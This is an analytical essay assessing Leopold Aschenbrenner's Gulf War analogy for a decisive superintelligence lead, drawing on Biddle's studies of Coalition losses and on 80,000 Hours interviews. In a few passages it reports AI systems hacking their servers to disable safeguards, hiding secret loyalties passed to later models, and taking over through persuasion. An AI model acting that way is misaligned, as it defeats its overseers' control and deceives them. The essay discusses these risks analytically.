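# The Gulf War as evidence for a decisive lead in AI: Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument and its critics

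## What Aschenbrenner says the Gulf War shows

In June 2024 the AI researcher and investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, could overpower any rival that was one to three years behind. He calls this a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat a rival's forces without taking significant casualties. His main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led alliance with better weapons drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost very few soldiers. He concludes that the United States must reach superintelligence before China.

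Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI, on a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company fired him in April 2024. He says it fired him for showing a safety document to outside experts, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He made the argument two months later in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on where AI is heading. Lawfare noted at the time that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. The fund lost most of its value in July 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*.

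### The war and his account of it

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The United States assembled an alliance of 39 nations, the Coalition, and sent a large force to the Gulf. The Coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, and after about six weeks it launched a ground attack that lasted 100 hours. The war was over by 28 February, sooner than most people had expected. *The Long Shadow of the Gulf War* (Lissner, 2016) quotes an American general who told the *Washington Post* before the war that it was "not inconceivable we could lose". American crews flew more than 85% of the air missions, and crews with precision weapons hit over ten times as many targets per flight as crews with ordinary bombs.

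In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner begins his account of the war by comparing the two armies. He writes that Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and that the Coalition barely matched it or had fewer troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. The figures in Wikipedia's *Gulf War* roughly fit this description, with over 950,000 Coalition soldiers against a million or more Iraqis, and 3,113 Coalition tanks against 5,500. Aschenbrenner's comparison leaves out aircraft, of which the Coalition had about 1,800 and Iraq a little over 700.

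Then he gives the result. The Coalition had 292 dead, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead and hundreds of thousands more wounded or captured. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. On those figures between 68 and 171 Iraqis died for each Coalition soldier, and Iraq lost nearly 100 tanks for each Coalition tank. In an interview that same month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner rounded this to a "100:1 kill ratio". (Enemy action accounts for only 147 of the 292 deaths, by Wikipedia's count.)

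Aschenbrenner attributes the outcome to equipment: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and fighter jets, better reconnaissance, and tank sights that reached further at night and through dust storms. He argues that this gap decided the war even though it "wasn't godlike or unfathomable". Much of the argument's appeal is that superintelligence would not have to produce anything miraculous, only the sort of weapons that human engineers would otherwise have taken two or three decades to develop.

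Aschenbrenner told Patel that the Coalition's lead was "maybe 20-30 years", but he does not derive the figure. Much depends on it, as the arithmetic below shows.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology decided the Gulf War.
2. Superintelligence would fit a century of military technology into less than a decade (the speed-up assumption).
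3. A lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence would therefore be worth decades of weapons development, and could be as decisive as the Coalition's lead over Iraq.
4. The leader could turn its inventions into weapons in quantity, because automated labour and robot factories would build them.

The 20 to 30 years measure weapons development at the ordinary human pace, while the one to three years are the calendar time between the leader's superintelligence and its rival's. The comparison depends on the assumption that superintelligence would speed up weapons development. A reader who doubts that assumption has no reason to compare a year's lead in AI to the coalition's lead in the Gulf War. Military analysts have also challenged the claim that technology decided the war.

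Aschenbrenner has to explain how new weapons would be built, because the Coalition fought with weapons it already had and crews trained to use them, while a superintelligence that had just designed a better missile would still need to have it manufactured. He argues that AI would soon solve robotics, that robots would then do the building, and that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year. He imagines "millions of missile interceptors; billions of drones". In an earlier chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he acknowledges that robots might cause "a few years of delay", which is as long as the lead he is talking about. He nonetheless thinks the leader could probably destroy even nuclear forces before they were used.

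### What the speed-up assumption rests on

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI systems can do scientific work, a country with enough chips can run billions of them around the clock, each smarter than the best human scientist. He thinks they could get through a century of human research and development in a matter of years. He illustrates this with the 20th century. At that pace, armies would have replaced horses and trenches with massed tanks within a couple of years, gained supersonic jets and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and had stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

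William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have since made a fuller case for the same rate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that if current trends hold until AI systems supply as much research effort as humans do, AI research effort will keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They expect the resulting sharp rise in total research effort to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

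But they expect some fields to speed up more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, since researchers can make progress there by reasoning and simulation. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, would speed up less. Weapons development includes both kinds of work. Software for breaking into a network or steering a drone could be developed relatively quickly. A new jet engine would take longer, because engineers have to run it on a test stand, fly it and work out why early versions fail. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligences will do as much of this as they can in simulation, and that robots working at ten times human speed are the "slow version". He also briefly concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down.

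So a century in a decade is best read as an average over many technologies, some of which would lag well behind it.

### How many years a lead is worth

The conversion itself is a single multiplication. A century in a decade is ten years of progress per calendar year, so:

lead in weapons development = lead in calendar time × speed-up

At a tenfold speed-up, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of weapons development, the range Aschenbrenner gives for the Gulf War. A one-year lead equals 10 years, half the low end of that range, and a six-month lead equals five years.

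He says "less than a decade", so ten is the slowest rate he has in mind. The table shows the same leads at faster rates, in years of weapons development.

| Lead in superintelligence | A century in 10 years (×10) | A century in 5 years (×20) | A century in 2.5 years (×40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 months | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 years | 20 | 40 | 80 |
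| 3 years | 30 | 60 | 120 |

A one-year lead would match the low end of the Gulf War range, 20 years, only if a century of technological progress fit into five years, and a six-month lead would match it only if that century fit into two and a half.

The gap also takes time to open, because gaining superintelligence does not immediately change the leader's arsenal. A two-year lead amounts to 20 years of weapons development only after the leader has worked at the faster pace for two years, and building the weapons in large numbers takes more time.

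### Why he thinks months could be enough

Aschenbrenner goes further than this arithmetic allows, writing that if AI improves fast enough, it is plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Under his own speed-up assumption, six months would produce five years of weapons development, at most a quarter of the lead he credits to the Coalition. He bases the claim on an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability once AI systems do the research that improves AI. The claim does not follow from the Gulf War, and he does not really try to derive it from the war.

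Aschenbrenner gives the numbers behind that in the earlier chapter. Better algorithms had been making AI training roughly three times more efficient each year, or about half an order of magnitude. He expected that by about 2027 the leading companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. If these sped up algorithmic progress tenfold, one year would bring five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold gain. He compares that to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, which he describes as going from a preschooler to a smart high-schooler. This time the jump would start from a system already as good as an expert AI researcher.

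The obstacle he takes most seriously is computing power, because a million times more research labour does not bring a million times more chips to run experiments on. He answers that researchers who make fewer mistakes and have better hunches about which experiments to run could get ten times as much out of the same chips. He points out that some human researchers already get that much more out of them than their colleagues do.

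On these figures, a rival six months behind would trail by about two and a half orders of magnitude, or roughly 300-fold, halfway through a year-long explosion. This is what Aschenbrenner means when he says months could separate "roughly human-level AI systems" from substantially superhuman ones.

Later work gives some support to the timescale. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* models how fast AI software improves compared with how fast the research effort behind it has had to grow. Software probably improves faster, which in the model is enough for progress to keep accelerating. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that few people still expect the jump to happen overnight, but that it could happen over months.

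To turn a 300-fold gap between two AI systems into a military victory with only months to spare, the leading side would need something faster to produce than a new generation of tanks and aircraft. Aschenbrenner suggests hacking good enough to shut down a rival's armed forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders and their families, and engineered bioweapons. His argument depends mostly on hacking, since it needs no factories. Whether hacking would work depends on how well armed forces can protect their networks or fight without them, and the 1991 war has no bearing on that. Both chapters introduce the idea with "perhaps".

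Aschenbrenner also cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, though for a slightly different purpose. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with about 500 Spaniards and Pizarro the Incas with about 300, helped, Aschenbrenner says, by better technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning". These conquests are arguably closer than the Gulf War to what he has in mind for a very new superintelligence. But the comparison is much looser, because both men relied heavily on local allies, and he gives no figure for the size of the lead.

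### Earlier versions of the idea

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had done a similar conversion five years before. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) considered more than victory over one rival. He was interested in a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage sufficient for complete world domination. He drew on 300 years of history, whereas Aschenbrenner uses one war. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, after the arrival of iron-hulled steamships, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. He concluded from cases like these that a 30-year lead had several times been enough to conquer everyone else, though he admitted that he was no historian.

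He then supposed that AI would make the future resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, so a three-year lead would amount to 30 to 300 years. He also equated six months with 15 to 150 years, but at those speeds six months amounts to 5 to 50 years. The low end of the corrected range is the same five years that Aschenbrenner's assumption yields.

Kokotajlo later gave up the essay's core argument about how one project could pull so far ahead by keeping its discoveries to itself. He came to think that the more widely AI progress is spread among competitors, the harder it is for any one of them to gain such a lead, though he still thought it was possible.

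In 2020 Kokotajlo returned to the subject on the online forum LessWrong, with a post asking what a 20-year lead in military technology might look like. Most of the post lists weapons he thought likely to matter in a conventional war around 2040, including drone swarms, rifles that aim themselves, rockets that deliver cargo across the world in minutes, and above all better systems for gathering information and directing troops. He called 20 years a "small" gap that AI might open quickly if it was "good but not godlike" at designing technology, and he thought the gap could be enough for a small group to take over the world. Aschenbrenner made nearly the same point four years later, using the Coalition's weapons in the Gulf War as his example. Kokotajlo added that if AI did take over, it would be far more likely to do so through persuasion and politics than through war.

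Multiplying calendar years by ten assumes that a year of progress always gives about the same advantage. In the readers' comments, Kokotajlo thought that a 20-year lead was worth much more today than in 1500, and probably more than in 1900. Someone replied that it should be worth less if technological progress has slowed since then, but neither of them offered a measurement.

Another reader asked about wars that the side with a lead of that size had failed to win. This reader's impression was that the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan had each been more than 20 years ahead. Kokotajlo replied that measuring a lead in years might not be very useful for such wars. He said the insurgents were completely up to date in some of the areas that mattered most, because a superpower had armed them, and the fighting was mostly over the loyalty of the population.

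## Two conclusions drawn from a decisive lead: a US project and a warning about concentrated power

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead of China, and he thinks only a government-led project could achieve that lead. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has published interviews and an article that also start from the idea that a lead in AI could let one side overpower everyone else. Some of the people in them worry more about who would control the winning side.

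### Why two years and not two months

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or change sides. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would end that dependence. Robots could police the population, AI systems could check each citizen for signs of dissent, and engineers could build the armed forces to obey one person. Such a regime might never fall, and it could impose its will abroad. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are and isn't assuming that democracies have better ones, so he wants people to stay free to disagree and correct their mistakes. He doesn't claim to know what the Chinese government would do with superintelligence, but he thinks its record is bad enough that nobody should take the risk.

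In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that American companies were well ahead but that China could catch up by building faster and by stealing. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he expected the largest cluster of AI chips to need 100 gigawatts. He also thought security at American AI companies was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the most valuable algorithms, or even a finished model. A stolen model would wipe out a lead of any length. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese spies have almost certainly got into every leading American lab.

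Aschenbrenner thinks the length of the lead matters for safety because he expects the leader to need a pause. At some point in the intelligence explosion, its researchers may no longer be sure they can control what they are building and might want to stop and check, for six months in his example. A country two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind, so it would almost certainly keep going.

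Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, used the same two figures in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that having two years rather than two months could make an enormous difference to aligning AI, meaning getting it to do what people intend, because AI systems at that stage might hack the servers they run on and disable the safeguards. He was talking about time in general, though, and a lead over China provides that time only if the leader is willing to give up some of the lead.

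That creates a problem for Aschenbrenner, because his military argument depends on the same two years. If a country used six months of its lead for safety, the remaining 18 months would, at the tenfold speed-up, give it a 15-year lead over its rival in weapons development, less than the lead he credits to the Coalition.

### The treaty he rejects and the deal he would offer

Aschenbrenner calls the hope that the United States and China will agree to develop AI safely "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, they will also have realised that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. Each would be tempted to cheat on any agreement and would expect the other to cheat too.

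He compares this with nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s were stable because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much from a secret crash programme. A world with no warheads would be much less stable, since the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks a treaty on superintelligence would have the same weakness.

Checking compliance would be hard too. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that inspectors can count missile silos, but limits on military AI are in software that no government will let a rival inspect. He was discussing AI in nuclear command, where Presidents Biden and Xi had nonetheless agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre pointed out that a country can keep to a rule without inspections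 if it would have followed the rule anyway. That doesn't help much with superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner says both countries badly want.

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty is strongest if a lead of months is enough to win. If a country that broke the treaty would need two or three years to get far enough ahead, as the Gulf War comparison suggests, the other side would have some chance of noticing and restarting its own programme. So if his argument rests on the 1991 war, a treaty is more workable than he allows.

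Aschenbrenner instead wants a deal with China once the United States is clearly going to win the race. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He models the deal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which was backed by American military power and in which countries gave up the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology.

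He thinks China would agree because it would have no better option. But China would be relying on a promise from a country that could by then defeat it easily, and he doesn't explain what would make the United States keep that promise. Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Advisor from 2021 to 2025, is sceptical of "grand bargains" with China. In an interview that 80,000 Hours reposted, Sullivan called competition between the two countries a "chronic condition" and argued for managing it with enough guardrails to prevent a war.

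### The Project

In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running the effort to build superintelligence. He presents this mainly as a forecast. He expects a reversal like the one in early 2020, when officials played down Covid for weeks and Congress then spent trillions of dollars. It would come once AI does something frightening, such as helping a novice make a bioweapon, or once investigators find Chinese spies in the labs. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

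In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls the proposed US project the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner says it need not be literal nationalisation. He imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the cloud companies, in which the Pentagon deals with the labs much as it deals with Boeing. The companies would be free to develop civilian uses once the dangerous period had passed. But he also says the venture would be "functionally a project of the national security state", so he and Dubach disagree partly about the word "nationalisation".

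Aschenbrenner's first reason for wanting a US project is security. He doubts that any private company could protect its model from a foreign intelligence service that had made stealing it the top priority. A government could vet and monitor the staff and guard the data centres. He also thinks a single project could slow down for safety more easily than competing companies, which would first have to agree to do so.

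Aschenbrenner doesn't want a company's chief executive to command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and he thinks one who did might be able to overthrow the government. He puts more trust in courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained American power. He would want the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, since the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was kept secret even from the Vice President.

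In Aschenbrenner's plan, the project would also include allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. His precedent is the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it without each other's consent.

He admits he isn't confident that the government would do any of this well, but he thinks private companies would do worse. He also thinks the government should start early, because proper security would take a couple of years to set up.

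### Other precedents for a decisive lead

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy group Forethought, reasoned similarly from other wars in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He gave three examples of new technology letting a smaller group overpower a larger one. The longbow helped a small English army defeat the French at Agincourt, industrial technology helped Britain build its empire, and the atomic bomb gave the United States a decisive advantage in the Second World War.

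Davidson used the examples to argue that a small group inside a country might build weapons good enough to overthrow its government. The examples are less precise evidence than the Gulf War, because he doesn't estimate how many years ahead the winners were. Agincourt is a particularly weak precedent for lasting power, since England later lost the Hundred Years' War.

The host, Rob Wiblin, then asked whether someone who took over the United States could take over the world. Davidson thought seizing the United States first might be the best way to do it, and gave an economic argument that he credited to Shulman. The British Empire grew from 1% of the world economy in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States already has about 25%, so a comparable rise would give it most of the world's output. This comparison has to use growth relative to the rest of the world, because multiplying 25% by eight would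 give 200%. Britain's economy grew about 8.6-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth would take the United States from 25% to about 74%.

But Britain's rise took 400 years, so the comparison shows how far a leader might pull ahead but is little guide to how fast. Davidson also relayed William MacAskill's suggestion that the leading country could use a temporary advantage to claim the sun's energy in space, nearly all of which misses the Earth. It would then have over 99.99% of the world's economic output without attacking anyone. Wiblin said that going from controlling the United States to dominating the world seemed "quite realistic" to him.

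80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* summarises Shulman's related view that if a country stayed out of an AI-driven boom, its rivals' economies could grow to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the size of its own, and it might eventually lose the power to resist them.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power and still can't make it do much that it doesn't want to do. North Korea has nuclear weapons, so the example would lose its force if superintelligence could disable them. Winter-Levy also cited Vietnam, as Kokotajlo's reader had, and the American defeat by the Taliban. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for several years after 1945, but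 it did not attack the Soviet Union. Its leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and they didn't want to start another war.

Scharre objects that armed forces take a long time to adopt new technology. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that American labs were six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He said a one-year advantage in the labs "means nothing" if the US military uses AI that is five or ten years behind the best available. Even a military that has bought the technology must work out how to fight with it. Scharre expects cyberwarfare to change much sooner, because software can be used there without new equipment. Aschenbrenner also emphasizes hacking when he argues that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

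### A large lead as a danger in itself

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile Rose Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours in April 2025 and updated that December, treats a large lead in AI as dangerous whether a company or a government holds it. 80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but says it is very uncertain about the scale of the problem and the solutions.

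The profile includes a fictional scenario that reads almost like a reply to *The Project*. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI sets off an intelligence explosion, with Chinese competitors only months behind. The US government, afraid of losing, puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI systems that advise the council. When the president tries to block a merger that would increase Apex's power, the council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China overtake the United States, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives are powerful enough to dictate terms to other countries, but they don't need to because their AI systems already steer every major decision in their favor.

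Aschenbrenner would say that American institutions exist to prevent this. But he counts generals who refuse illegal orders among those institutions, and in his account of dictatorship he expects machines to replace the people who might refuse. An American president with an obedient robot army would also be free of that restraint.

Davidson describes how this could happen. Armies might treat AI systems like guns, letting them carry out any order the user gives and holding the user responsible afterwards. Someone inside an AI lab could also give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally until they had a chance to help that person take power. Once AI systems did the lab's research, they could pass the loyalty on to every later model, with few people there to notice. Davidson thought the AI systems of 2025 were not clever enough to hide such a loyalty well.

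His remedies include controls on how a lab's own staff use its models, published rules for how those models should behave, and broad access to the best systems where that is safe. Broad access is hard to combine with Aschenbrenner's secure project, but the other two remedies are compatible with it, since a government could publish the rules its AI systems follow while guarding the systems.

### Whether a rival would wait

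If superintelligence is as decisive as Aschenbrenner says, a country losing the race has a strong reason to attack before it is too late. He accepts this in a footnote, where he writes that there will be a limited time before the leader has pulled away for good, and that its rivals will have "a big incentive" to disable its computing clusters first.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that each great power can threaten to sabotage the others' AI projects, with cyberattacks or if necessary with strikes on data centres, and so discourage them from trying to dominate through AI. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025), argues that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it self-defeating. If the winner takes everything, the loser has reason to start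 a war, and both sides have reason to neglect safety. An adviser in Beijing who found the Gulf War comparison convincing would have good reason to recommend sabotage.

Aschenbrenner replies that a clear American lead would be more stable than a close race, in which each side would fear that the other was about to win and new weapons would keep upsetting the balance. If the United States were clearly ahead, he argues, China would know it had lost and would take the deal. He also wants the project to protect its data centres from attack and, according to Dubach, wants the United States to back up that protection with nuclear deterrence.

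This is persuasive for the period after the leader has become too strong to stop. Before then, a growing lead gives the rival a reason to act while it still can. The leader's clusters would be worth attacking until its new weapons were built. A threat of nuclear retaliation might deter a missile strike, but it would be much less believable as a response to a cyberattack or a fire that nobody could trace. Offering the deal earlier might give China less reason to attack, but by Aschenbrenner's reasoning an early agreement wouldn't hold.

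### The race in late 2026

The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones by months rather than years. Scharre supposed a gap of at most 12 months, which is half of what Aschenbrenner calls a healthy lead.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended the kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted, a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* credits his essays with bringing the idea into the mainstream. But the leading American developers are still separate, competing companies. His forecast of a project in 2027 or 2028 could still come true, although he wanted the government to begin a couple of years before the intelligence explosion.

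In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. This came sooner than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought China would negotiate only once it knew it had lost the race, and the race is still close. However, a dialogue is far from a treaty, and this one places no limit on what either country builds.

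## Why the Coalition lost so few soldiers

Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the claim that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology decided the Gulf War. Military analysts spent much of the 1990s arguing about why the Coalition lost so few soldiers. Stephen Biddle concluded in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that better weapons would not have kept losses so low without many Iraqi mistakes. Biddle and his critics were writing about 1991 and what the Pentagon should learn from it, not about AI.

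### Checking Aschenbrenner's figures

Biddle counts 240 Coalition dead among 795,000 troops, and Aschenbrenner counts 292. On either count, the Coalition lost roughly one soldier in 3,000. That is less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, and less than a twentieth of Germany's when it conquered Poland and France. Even the most accurate published forecast of Coalition losses was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

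Aschenbrenner's figure of 31 Coalition tanks lost, if anything, understates the Coalition's advantage. Biddle credits the Iraqis with destroying only 15, so Aschenbrenner's figure presumably includes tanks lost in other ways.

His claim that the Coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers is much weaker. Many people believed it at the time. Grant (1991), a military analyst writing days after the ceasefire, described one force defeating "another of equal size". But wartime estimates of the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait were far too high. US Central Command estimated 547,000 troops, while the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study for the US Air Force, later put the number on the eve of the ground attack at 200,000 to 220,000. Biddle thinks nobody will ever know the true figure, but he has no doubt that the Coalition outnumbered the Iraqis overall.

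But the odds were often close to even in the battles that mattered most. At Medina Ridge an American brigade attacked a dug-in brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. In 40 minutes the Americans destroyed its armour and killed 340 men without a casualty. So the Coalition's low losses are still remarkable and need explaining, even though the comparison of whole armies that Aschenbrenner starts from is wrong.

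### Why no single cause is enough

Six weeks of bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the area, but less than 24% of the Republican Guard's. About 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. Many crews surrendered, but Biddle estimates that at least 600 tanks and 600 other vehicles fought back. Bourque agrees in *Correcting Myths About the Persian Gulf War* that the Guard fought, "bravely but ineptly". In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks. At that rate, the 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed about 160 Coalition vehicles, but they destroyed about 40.

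Better tanks don't explain the low losses either. The US Army's M1A1 had thermal sights, which pick up heat through darkness and dust, and better armour and ammunition than Iraq's Soviet-designed T-72s. But most US Marine tank crews fought in M60A1s, a 1960s-era tank with none of these advantages, and the Marines lost a smaller share of their tanks than the Army did. The M60A1 was about as many years old as Aschenbrenner says the Coalition was ahead. At the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s almost always lose practice battles to an American unit that plays the enemy with simulated T-72s.

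Both comparisons have weaknesses. The Marines still had Coalition aircraft overhead, and Biddle himself thinks air power did a lot to keep their losses down. He describes the unit that plays the enemy in the exercises as nearly free of error, so the exercises are evidence of what excellent crews can do with inferior tanks, and most armies don't have crews that good.

The remaining explanation is Iraqi incompetence. The Iraqis did fight poorly, but the Israelis in 1967, the British fighting the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Royal Marines fighting Argentine conscripts in 1982 also faced much less capable soldiers, and all had loss rates at least ten times the Coalition's. Biddle admits that nobody can measure skill precisely, so the skill gap may have been widest in 1991, but he sees no evidence that it was wide enough to explain a tenfold difference.

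His own explanation is that weapons and mistakes multiplied each other's effect. A badly hidden position would not matter much against infantry with short-range machine guns. It would matter more against a 1960s tank that could hit it from 1,000 metres in daylight, and it is fatal against a tank whose crew can see in the dark and hit it with the first shot from 3,000 metres. As weapons improve, the same mistake gets more soldiers killed, but an army that avoids it exposes far fewer targets.

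### The Battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's main example is the Battle of 73 Easting. On the afternoon of 26 February 1991, in a sandstorm, three troops (company-sized units) of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Iraqi Republican Guard. The Americans had 68 armoured vehicles. They destroyed 113 Iraqi ones and lost one vehicle and one man to Iraqi fire.

The Iraqis had parked their tanks on the surface and piled loose sand around them. On a flat desert the piles marked the targets, and American crews saw their shells pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it and keep going. Western crews put their tanks below ground level, where thermal sights can't detect them and solid earth stops a shell.

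The Iraqi commanders had also posted lookouts, but they gave no warning, even though one word over the radio would have been enough. A captured lieutenant said he realised he was under attack when the turret of the tank next to him blew off.

Coalition aircraft had destroyed relatively few of the brigade's tanks, but they made this second mistake much more damaging. Iraqi crews knew that pilots aimed at vehicles, so they usually stayed out of them. When the first American shells landed, many thought it was another air raid and ran for the shelters. In one part of the battlefield, 18 minutes passed between first contact with the main Iraqi line and the first return fire. If the lookouts had warned them, the crews would have been in their tanks.

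American skill mattered too. The regiment kept a tight formation through the sandstorm, and its crews hit with 85% of their shots at ranges of up to 2,000 metres.

### Refighting the battle on a computer

After the war, researchers reconstructed the battle minute by minute from documents, surveys of the ground and interviews with the Americans who fought it. Analysts then simulated it in Janus, an Army combat simulation, with different combinations of Iraqi mistakes and American advantages. The table shows how many American vehicles were lost in the runs Biddle reports. "Mistakes" here means only the poor positions and the lack of warning.

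| Iraqi mistakes | US advantages | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the real battle | All | 2 |
| Poor positions only | All | about 2 |
| No warning only | All | 5 |
| Neither | All | almost 50 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both | All, but a strung-out advance | more than 25 |

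When the Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost over 70% of their vehicles despite their better equipment, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. When the Iraqis corrected only one mistake, American losses were still five or fewer, so a defender facing 1991 weapons gained almost nothing from correcting just one.

The same table is also good evidence that technology mattered. When the only Iraqi mistake was poor positions, thermal sights cut American losses from 39 vehicles to about two. Without thermal sights or air supremacy, the Americans lost 40 vehicles even to an enemy who made both mistakes. But in the last run, where the regiment arrived in small groups spread over about 30 kilometres, it lost more than 25 vehicles despite having every technological advantage.

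I would be wrong to read the figure of almost 50 as the price of a few shovels and a radio call.

Every crew in Janus has American skill unless the analysts specify otherwise, and they had entered only two of the Iraqis' many mistakes. With those two removed, the Americans were in effect fighting equally skilled soldiers in Iraqi tanks. The real Republican Guard could not have reached that standard without sweeping reforms.

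The result also depends on how the defenders dig in their tanks. In Biddle's run without mistakes, each Iraqi tank sits in a deep pit with a ramp, so that it stays out of sight until its crew has a target. The Army ran its own version in which only the hull was below ground, and American losses were much closer to those in the runs with one mistake.

The simulation is also limited because the Americans followed the same route in every run. The regiment's real orders were to find the Iraqi defences and hold them in place for heavier forces coming up behind, so a commander who was losing many tanks might have stopped and called for artillery. One officer who fought there told Biddle that his plan would have been the same in all these conditions, but that he might not have stuck to it after losing half his vehicles. The base case comes close to the real battle, with two American losses in the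 simulation and one in reality, but that can't confirm the results for battles that never happened.

### The 1997 debate

In 1997 the journal *International Security* published three replies to Biddle's article, and he answered them point by point in a longer paper, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997).

Daryl Press argued that either the Coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough alone to keep its losses low. His evidence for skill was the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, whereas the Coalition was mostly attacking prepared positions. Press's evidence for technology was Wadi al Batin, where M1A1s won at such short range that he thought even skilled defenders could not have stopped them. Biddle answered that at least 76 Iraqi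 T-72s, firing from a standstill at point-blank range, scored no more than 11 hits. The Iraqis still destroyed four M1A1s there by hitting them in the side or rear, where the armour is thinner. Better gunners who waited for such shots would have destroyed more.

Biddle also complains that Press answered an easier question. Press was explaining why the victory was one-sided, as he thought Israel's was in 1967, while Biddle wanted to know why the Coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's. Biddle is right that the questions differ, but Press's may matter more for Aschenbrenner's argument. At ten times its actual loss rate, the Coalition would have had about 2,400 dead, but it would still have defeated the Iraqi army in Kuwait quickly and completely. If technology alone could have achieved that, Aschenbrenner's first premise is stronger than Biddle's article suggests. But Press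 thought skill alone could have achieved it too, in which case the Coalition didn't need the technological lead.

*The Linkage of Air and Ground Power in the Future of Conflict* (Keaney, 1997) also commented on Biddle's article. According to Biddle, Keaney gave most of the credit to air power, which he thought had left the Iraqis unable to move, bring up reinforcements or coordinate their actions. There is good evidence for part of this. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) describes how a radar aircraft spotted at least two Iraqi brigades driving south on the night of 30 January, and Coalition aircraft stopped both before they reached the Saudi border.

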